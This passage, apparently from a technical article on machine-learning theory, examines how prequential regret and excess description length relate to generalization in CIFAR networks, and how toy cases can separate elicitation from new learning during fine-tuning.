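Removing this term would not be enough to make the bound useful. To get from an expected regret to a statement about one network, the proof multiplies the regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence. Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 code is 45,300 bits long, and its regret is about the same if the final training loss is close to zero. Multiplying that by 40 gives 1.8 million bits. A useful bound of this kind would need a much smaller multiplier as well as a code for the weights that doesn't depend on the choice of training images.

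### What the correlation measures

The evidence for using the regret to predict test error is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a sample of 15,000 images, and calculated the regret with a block code of up to 40 blocks. They compared it with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on test and training images. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the Pearson correlation between the regret and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.88 (Spearman) and 0.68 to 0.69 (Kendall). An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had Pearson correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors.

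For CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images and again found correlations above 0.9. Three networks were outliers with negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. All three underfitted badly, with training accuracy below 25%, because a setting pulled their weights strongly towards zero. The theorem's condition excludes such networks.

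The 540 networks represent only 27 combinations of depth and training settings, each repeated with different seeds and samples. All are residual networks, one family of image classifiers.

There is also a link between the two quantities that has nothing to do with description length. Dividing the regret by the number of training labels gives

regret per label = (average prequential loss − test loss) + (test loss − training loss).

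The second bracket is the generalization gap in loss, so the regret contains the quantity it is supposed to predict. The regret and the gap correlate strongly if the first bracket varies little between networks or rises with the gap. The regret is still useful in practice, since one can calculate it without a test set. Each block serves as test data before the network trains on it, which makes the regret resemble a form of validation, so a high correlation is weak evidence that short descriptions cause good generalization.

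### Excess description length

Multiplied by the number of training labels, the first bracket is known as the excess description length. Researchers introduced it in January 2026 for fine-tuning, the further training of a network that already has some abilities:

excess description length = prequential code length of the training labels − number of training labels × test loss of the final network.

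The excess code length is the number of bits used to encode the training labels beyond what the final network would need for the same number of new labels. For independent examples, its expected value is the sum, over all stages of training, of the difference between the network's expected test loss at that stage and at the end. This sum can't be negative if training never increases the expected test loss.

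Subtracting test loss instead of training loss separates learning from memorising. The table compares the two measures on 1,000 yes/no labels in idealised cases. A network that memorises gives even odds on every new input. In the facts case, each example is a question about one of 200 facts, chosen at random, and the network can answer only if it has seen that fact before.

| Case | Prequential code | Training loss, total | Test loss × 1,000 | Regret | Excess description length |
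| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels, not memorised | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels, memorised | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Choosing among 8 known rules | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Learning 200 separate facts | 199 | 0 | 7 | 199 | 192 |

*All values are in bits. The last row gives expected values.*

Memorising random labels produces a large regret but no excess description length. The excess is zero because the network gives even odds on the labels of new inputs. If it instead gave confident forecasts of 90% and 10%, its test loss would be 1.74 bits per label and the excess description length would be about −740 bits. This would violate the assumption that training does not raise the test loss.

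The third row models elicitation, in which a few examples bring out an ability that the network already has. If a learner starts out considering eight rules equally likely and ends up certain of one of them, its total code length for the labels is exactly 3 bits by the chain rule, however many examples it saw. A yes/no label carries at most one bit on average, but a single label can account for all 3. For example, if only one of the eight rules predicts "yes" for the first input and the label is "yes", the learner gave that label a probability of 1/8 and now knows the rule.

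In the last row, the network has to acquire the facts one at a time. If there are K facts, each saving Δ bits once known, the expected excess description length after n examples is about

KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

At first it grows with the square of n, because a new fact lowers the loss only on test questions about that fact. The value per example therefore rises until about 1.8K examples, where K is the number of facts, and then falls. For 200 facts, the peak comes after about 360 examples, when the network has seen five-sixths of the facts. In the elicitation case, the value per example falls as soon as the rule is known. These differences in shape and size are the proposed way to tell whether fine-tuning taught a network something new or brought out what was already there.

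Two more toy cases show what can distort such a reading. A rule that saves one bit on 5% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits, so a rare but important ability has little effect on the average. Many tasks also require a particular format, such as starting every reply with "The answer is". A network learns the format within a few examples, and the bits this saves can hide its slower learning of the answers. Counting only the bits spent on the answers avoids this problem.

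The measure also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose one run brings the loss down steadily from 1 bit to 0.2 over the first 100 labels, and another run with a lower learning rate takes 1,000 labels to reach the same final loss. Their excess description lengths are 40 and 400 bits, although the two networks are equally good. Comparisons therefore need to use the same algorithm. Even then, if learning a simple rule from scratch and selecting an old ability both take 3 bits, the measure can't show which one happened.
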